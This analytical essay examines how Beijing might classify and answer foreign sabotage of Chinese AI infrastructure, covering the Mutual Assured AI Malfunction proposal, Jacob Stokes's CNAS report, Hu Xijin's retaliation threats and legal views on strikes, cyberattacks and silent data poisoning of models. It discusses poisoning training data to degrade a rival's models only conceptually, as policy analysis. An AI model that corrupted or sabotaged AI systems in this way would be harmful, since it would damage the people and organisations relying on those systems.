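The foreign intrusions that Beijing has publicized were mostly espionage. Since 2025, American researchers and former officials have debated the more destructive step of damaging a rival's AI infrastructure so that it can't finish building artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI would match people at a wide variety of tasks, and superintelligence would far surpass them at nearly all tasks. If someone tried such sabotage in China, Beijing would have to decide whether the attempt was a crime, a violation of its sovereignty or the first attack of a war.

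### A proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. His coauthors were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument for its critics. It runs roughly as follows:

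1. A country that alone controlled superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that even its nuclear-armed rivals might be at its mercy.
2. The rivals would not trust a promise to use this power peacefully, so they would regard the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They would sabotage the project before it succeeded, beginning with small disruptions and moving to severe ones if those failed.
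4. Because every government expects this, none makes an open bid for dominance, and all have a reason to negotiate limits and let others verify them.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. But under the AI proposal, the saboteur acts because of what a rival is building, before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, but much of it would be preventive in the usual legal sense, since the project might be months or years from producing a weapon. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors.

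Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is a single event that the other side can see and trace, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. They add that governments regard training a model as legitimate and firing missiles at data centers as "beyond the pale".

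A government could also attack because of a false alarm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington then sabotages a project that does not exist. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to check. They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race itself. They may be right about the cause, but the risk of a mistaken attack would remain.

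Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at the RAND Corporation, prefer a strategy they call "AGI Rideout". Under this strategy, the United States would make its own AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could tolerate a rival's progress.

Most of this debate has assumed that the United States leads and that China is the likely saboteur. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that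 people in the field regard such attacks as a serious possibility. Delaney notes that the same logic applies if the two countries trade places.

### Stokes's report and the strikes in the Gulf

*Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, does treat China as the target. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, works at CNAS and is a former national security aide in the Obama administration. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers what each government might do. One recommendation is that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

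At an online event on September 3, Stokes called on the United States to prepare for extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centers, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (2026). He wanted the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence such a step would require. He also acknowledged that it could lead to full-scale war between the two countries, as the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 reported in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026).

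Headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) focused on the strikes. Stokes asked officials to study them but did not recommend them. A president who accepted three of his report's findings would have little reason to attack. CNAS finds that AGI would not automatically give either country dominance, that China's AI community does not pursue it as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley does, and that AGI's arrival might be impossible to observe.

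Stokes thought digital sabotage would be less dangerous than bombing. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes the report's suggestion that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

On March 1, 2026, just after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power, and further damage from the water used to put out the fires, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps then listed dozens of other sites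 belonging to American companies.

The Gulf strikes show that a government at war may treat commercial data centers as targets. They are weaker evidence of how a country would react to such an attack in peacetime, because the war had begun before the drone strikes. Iran's motive also differed from the one in the American debate, which is to stop what the computers might one day produce. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site supported American military and intelligence operations, so Iran was attacking it for what its computers were already doing.

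Iran also hit an American company's property in other countries. If an American missile destroyed a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia, it would violate Malaysia's territory. Beijing could say that Washington had damaged its development interests, but it would have a much weaker claim that anyone had attacked China.

### Chinese reactions

The strongest Chinese answer came from Hu Xijin, a retired editor-in-chief of the state-run Global Times who has a large online following. On September 4, Hu (2026) argued in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* that China should treat an American strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate without hesitation. He proposed striking American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and hitting the United States itself with intercontinental missiles carrying conventional warheads. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads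 ready for use as soon as possible.

Hu called himself a private Chinese citizen and a retired media worker, and said that officials in both countries avoid public hypotheticals about an extreme showdown. He wanted to deter Americans like Stokes from even considering a strike, so he had a reason to make the response sound as certain and painful as possible. His article is good evidence of what a well-known nationalist commentator wants Americans to believe, but poor evidence of what the Central Military Commission has planned.

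Even so, Hu's position fits China's declared doctrine fairly well. In his account, China would wait for an American attack before striking back, and would use conventional weapons even against the American mainland. He did not suggest that the loss of a data center would release China from its no-first-use pledge. He treated nuclear weapons as a last resort in a war fought first with conventional weapons.

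Attacks on some of his targets would be hard to justify under that doctrine. An American data center in the Asia-Pacific might be in Japan or Singapore. If China bombed one in Singapore after an American strike on the mainland, Singaporeans could reasonably say that China had attacked a country that had done nothing to it. Beijing would have to argue, as Iran did in the Gulf, that who owns a building matters more than which country it is in. The conventional intercontinental missile raises a different problem, because American satellites would detect the launch but nobody in Washington could be sure what kind of warhead it carried.

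Other Chinese commentators disputed the reasons for a strike. The news site Guancha, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), called the data centers civilian infrastructure and accused the report of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking them. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, told Kankan News (2026) that Americans were wrong to treat AGI like a nuclear weapon. He compared AGI to the internet, saying that almost every other technology will be built on it, and asked whether anyone would call the internet a weapon. Both positions imply that a strike would be an attack on the ordinary economy rather than on an arms program, but neither establishes how China would classify it.

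Hu (2026) returned to the subject five days later in *胡锡进：美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲*. He conceded that a think tank's report is not American policy, but urged Chinese think tanks to publish warnings to match it. The only Chinese official he quoted was foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, who had told Washington to stop making false accusations. She was responding to a charge that Chinese companies had copied American models, and her remark had nothing to do with military strikes.

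Hu's two articles and the Taiwanese account of the dispute cite no legal scholar, PLA officer or Chinese official on how China would classify sabotage of AI infrastructure. Officials may have addressed the question elsewhere or decided it in private. In its July 2026 position paper, the foreign ministry asks countries to stop sabotaging one another's critical infrastructure, but it gives no threshold for self-defense.

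### Four kinds of attack

Suppose a Chinese company trains its largest models at a site in Inner Mongolia. A foreign government could attack the site openly, damage it covertly, wreck it with a cyberattack, or secretly corrupt its data and models. Five facts would probably influence how Beijing classified the attack: whether it violated Chinese territory, how soon investigators could trace it, how much physical harm it did, which legally protected interests it affected, and whether the site also served the PLA or the nuclear forces.

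The table applies those tests to each case. Its labels, responses and confidence levels are inferences from China's laws, position papers, textbooks and past conduct. Beijing has not endorsed any of these inferences.

| | Open military strike | Covert physical damage | Destructive cyberattack | Silent corruption of data or models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory violated | Yes, beyond serious dispute | Yes, if a foreign state was responsible | Yes, on China's 2021 view of sovereignty | Yes on China's view, but disputed abroad |
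| Attribution | Within hours | Slow, and it may look like an accident | Days to years, seldom beyond dispute | Perhaps never, because nobody may notice |
| Physical harm | Ruined buildings, probably deaths | Fire or lost power, possibly deaths | Anything from lost files to ruined equipment | None at first |
| Interest named in law | Sovereignty, territorial integrity, security, development interests | Sovereignty, security, development interests | Sovereignty, security, development interests | Sovereignty, development interests |
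| Military or nuclear overlap | Would enlarge the response | Could turn a police matter into a military one | Could look like the opening of a war | Matters if the PLA relies on the model |
| Likely label (inference) | Armed attack | Crime or terrorism at first; armed attack only if grave and traced | Violation of sovereignty; armed attack if it kills many people | Violation of sovereignty |
| Range of responses (inference) | Strikes on American forces, up to general war | Arrests, expulsions, sanctions, secret retaliation; force in a grave case | Accusations, sanctions, digital retaliation; force in a grave case | Protests, wanted notices, repairs, digital retaliation |
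| Confidence | High on the label, low on the scale of response | Low | Moderate if nobody dies, low otherwise | Moderate in peacetime, low in a crisis |

The four cases differ least in the row on legal interests. All four attacks would threaten China's development interests, which is enough under the National Defense Law to justify mobilization at home. Only the open strike is plainly an armed attack, the constitution's condition for declaring a state of war.

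### An open strike

If American missiles destroyed the site in Inner Mongolia, Beijing would not need the theory of a political first shot to argue that the United States fired first. The missiles would be the first use of weapons and would also start hostilities. Peng and Yao's theory causes trouble when the two sides disagree about who owns the territory. No government disputes that Inner Mongolia is Chinese, so outsiders could agree that the United States had fired first without taking a side in a territorial dispute.

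China's promise to counterattack if attacked has no exception for limited strikes, so it would still apply if Washington announced that it had hit one dangerous project and wanted no wider war. Delaney suggests that countries willing to accept a regime of mutual sabotage should build data centers away from cities and military facilities, so that attacks would kill fewer people. China is already building large ones in thinly populated parts of the north and northwest, according to Hu, who cites American press reports. Remote sites could save lives, but they would do little to avert retaliation, because a strike on one would still be an attack on Chinese territory.

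The size of the response is much harder to predict. China has avoided open war with the United States since Korea, and it did not use force after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But Washington called that bombing a mistake, which let Beijing hold back without formally accepting an attack. Beijing would not have that excuse if an American president had publicly ordered the destruction of a Chinese data center. China's leaders would also face a public that had read articles like Hu's. They might choose a single strike on an American base in the Pacific, hoping both sides could stop there, or they might conclude that more American missiles were coming and attack on a large scale.

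The plain wording of China's no-first-use pledge would forbid a nuclear response to such sabotage. Some Chinese analysts have proposed exceptions to the pledge, but none fits this case well. The closest is for the destruction of a major dam, which could drown a city, whereas the loss of a data center could set back an industry.

The danger is greater if the site does more than train commercial models. PLA engineers have studied how to use AI to combine warnings from satellites and radars. If the building in Inner Mongolia also processed those warnings, or shared a network with a missile command, the strike could weaken China's ability to detect a nuclear attack. Chinese leaders might then wonder whether the stated target was the real one. American planners might not know about the military link, and Beijing would have good reason to keep it secret.

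Most Chinese and American data centers are inside their own countries, which *Data Center Warfare*, from the Modern War Institute, says protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Their location protects them because of how an attack would be classified. A missile could reach Inner Mongolia, but the attacker would have to accept that China would probably call it war.

### Covert physical damage

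Suppose a fire destroys half the servers at the site and nobody claims responsibility. The local fire service and police would be the first to classify it. Data centers sometimes burn by accident, and the company might spend weeks suspecting a contractor before anyone suspected a foreign government.

The United States faced a comparable problem in 1916, before it entered the First World War, when German agents blew up a large store of munitions on the Black Tom pier in New York harbor. *Attacking Big Data*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's research center on the law of war, cites the explosion as an example of sabotage outside open war. Many Americans at first thought it was an accident, and an international commission did not hold Germany responsible until 1939. Although the attack was physical, deadly and on American soil, it did not bring the United States into the war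 at the time, because Washington could not prove who had done it.

Chinese investigators today have far better tools, and they might identify a foreign agency within days. Beijing would still have options that an open strike would not leave it. It could announce the finding and face pressure to act on it, keep the finding secret and retaliate in kind, or charge the individuals as spies or terrorists, which would present the event as a crime and leave time for diplomacy. Peng and Yao's passage would permit a military response, since it covers violations by organizations as well as states. The Chinese legal scholar Xu Mincai holds that an armed attack must reach a certain gravity. By that standard, a fire in an empty server hall might not qualify, but one that killed forty technicians might.

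Confidence in this case is low mainly because China's record contains no close precedent. Myanmar's shelling of a Yunnan village in 2015 injured Chinese citizens, but Beijing accepted that the shells had gone astray. That would differ from a fire that Chinese leaders believed a rival had set deliberately to keep the country from acquiring its most important technology.

### A destructive cyberattack

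Foreign hackers might instead erase the company's models or ruin the equipment that runs them. Delaney, like Stokes, expects governments to tolerate this better than bombing. Delaney writes that cyberattacks are already normal between rivals, while physical strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside accepted conduct. China's behavior so far partly supports this, since it answered alleged American intrusions with accusations, protests and wanted notices.

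Most of those cases, however, involved stolen information. The nearest precedent for destruction is Stuxnet, the software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and came to light in 2010. Many lawyers argue that it was a use of force, but according to the Lieber Institute, no state has ever officially said so. If Iran did not call damage to its nuclear equipment a use of force, Beijing might well not use the term for damage to a data center. But Iran was much weaker than its suspected attackers and had few good ways to respond. China has many more, and its leaders might think that silence would invite a second attack.

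The PLA's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* predicted that China's opponents would tolerate digital attacks more readily than bombing. Stokes makes the same prediction about China, but neither source promises that its own side would be so tolerant.

The target could matter more than the method. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that a victim may see an attack on it as more escalatory than the attacker intended. Beijing would probably call an attack that erased one company's models a violation of sovereignty, a label it has used before. If the same attack also cut power to a nearby city in January and people froze, its effects would resemble those of a bombing, and Beijing might classify it the same way. Beijing would be responding to those effects even if the attacker had meant only to erase the models.

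### Silent corruption, and what the lawyers say about it

Data poisoning is the least noticeable form of sabotage because everything keeps running. The attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model behaves badly. The engineers in Inner Mongolia might notice only that their new system performed worse than they had hoped, and blame themselves. In that case, Beijing wouldn't know there was an attack to classify.

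Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, legal scholars at American University and Brigham Young University, have examined whether the United States could lawfully do this to China. Writing for the Lieber Institute, they reach these conclusions:

- Data poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force, so it would not normally give China a right of self-defense.
- It could still be a prohibited intervention, which means coercing another state in matters that international law leaves to that state. This depends on what the attacker wants the corruption to achieve, and whether the data belong to a company or a ministry matters less.
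- No rule of international law makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, so a carefully limited operation might break no rule at all.

Corn and Jensen say they are not advocating such operations. Their view is one reading of unsettled law, and it conflicts with Beijing's December 2021 paper on sovereignty in cyberspace. An American lawyer could therefore approve an operation as a lawful act short of force and a Chinese lawyer could call it a violation of sovereignty, both in good faith, but neither view would make it an armed attack.

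China would therefore probably respond much as it did to the alleged intrusions of recent years. The main uncertainty is what the model was used for. If a power company or a hospital had come to depend on it, the corruption might kill people long after the attack. If the PLA used it to plan supplies or interpret radar, officers who discovered the corruption during a crisis over Taiwan would have to ask what else had gone wrong. They might interpret the sabotage as preparation for war, even if a foreign agency had carried it out two years earlier to slow a commercial product.

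A false suspicion of sabotage could have much the same effect as real sabotage. Models fail for many reasons, but an engineer under pressure might blame a foreign saboteur for his own mistake, and Beijing would then be deciding how to punish an attack that never happened.

### Whether a bid for superintelligence is itself aggression

Defenders of sabotage would reverse all these labels. RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman had criticized threats to sabotage AI projects as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the country seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the coercive one, and that its pursuit "can be considered an act of war". On this view, the saboteur is defending itself even if nobody has yet fired a weapon.

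This argument closely resembles Peng and Yao's political first shot. In both, a peaceful act begins the conflict, so the side that uses force first can still call itself the defender. The side that claims an injury also decides whether it took place. An American official who accepted the claim about superintelligence would find it hard to object in principle to a Chinese textbook's claim that a flag on a disputed ridge can start a war.

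The two arguments differ on timing. In Peng and Yao's argument, the violation has already happened when the shooting starts, because the engineers have built their hut on the ridge. A superintelligence project has not yet harmed its rivals, and it may fail or never be used against anyone. The case for sabotage therefore rests on a prediction, which makes it closer to preventive war than to the reprisal that the 2001 textbook seems to describe. Its supporters would answer that by the time the harm is visible, the victim may have lost the power to resist. That is a serious point if superintelligence would bring sudden and total dominance, but a much weaker one if, as CNAS argues, a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and weapons, which would take resources and might fail.

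Corn and Jensen rejected the claim on legal grounds. They found China's development of AI "extremely unlikely" to count as an armed attack or even an imminent one, so the United States could not invoke self-defense against it. An open strike on the site in Inner Mongolia would therefore be an unlawful use of force, and China would have a good claim to self-defense under the UN Charter when it responded. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may change, but the response to Stokes's report suggests that they had not by September 2026. The American arms analyst William Hartung called strikes based on how China might use its data centers the height of recklessness, and Hu called them a declaration of war.

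Beijing could also use the argument that a bid for superintelligence is an act of war. The American lead in AI amounts to months, and the heads of American companies have publicly discussed how a small lead might grow. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A Chinese planner could say that the United States had committed the first act of war and that a strike on a data center in Texas would be a counterattack.

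China's published doctrine gives that planner little support. Even the 2001 textbook requires a violation of sovereignty and territorial integrity, and an American company that trains a model in Texas has not intruded on Chinese territory. The planner would have to argue that the project was so grave a threat to China's security or development interests that it counted as an attack. Chinese law treats such threats as grounds for mobilization, and the white papers reject preventive war. Delaney similarly thinks that China would have to radically rethink its foreign and military policy before taking drastic action against American AI. China's leaders might do so if they believed they were about to lose everything, but they would be abandoning the rule of striking second rather than interpreting it broadly.

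### Sabotage as a warning

Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to warn a rival as well as delay it. A government would begin with mild disruptions to express its concern, then move to harsher ones, so that the rival learned what the government would not tolerate. They also argue that the scheme works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, because the risk of losing a project still deters a country.

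These two claims are hard to reconcile. If the engineers in Inner Mongolia believe their fire was an accident, they have received no warning and will rebuild. Washington might take the rebuilding as defiance and order a more damaging attack. If investigators then traced both attacks at once, Beijing would discover what looked like a campaign already under way, without having had a chance to respond to the first attack. Washington could avoid this by telling Beijing privately what it had done. But that would remove the doubt about attribution, which is the main thing that keeps covert damage from counting as an armed attack in the table above.

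The two governments could instead tell each other in advance which acts they would treat as attacks. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for further talks. By early September officials were preparing a first formal dialogue on AI safety, according to 愛傳媒, which cites Reuters. China has so far preferred not to name its thresholds for cyberattacks, because an adversary could then operate just below them, and it has the same reason not to name them for attacks on data centers. An open strike hardly needs a published threshold, since an American president can already guess how Beijing would describe it. Silence is riskier in covert cases, because a saboteur could believe he was staying well below the level of war and learn that he was wrong only when China retaliated with missiles.
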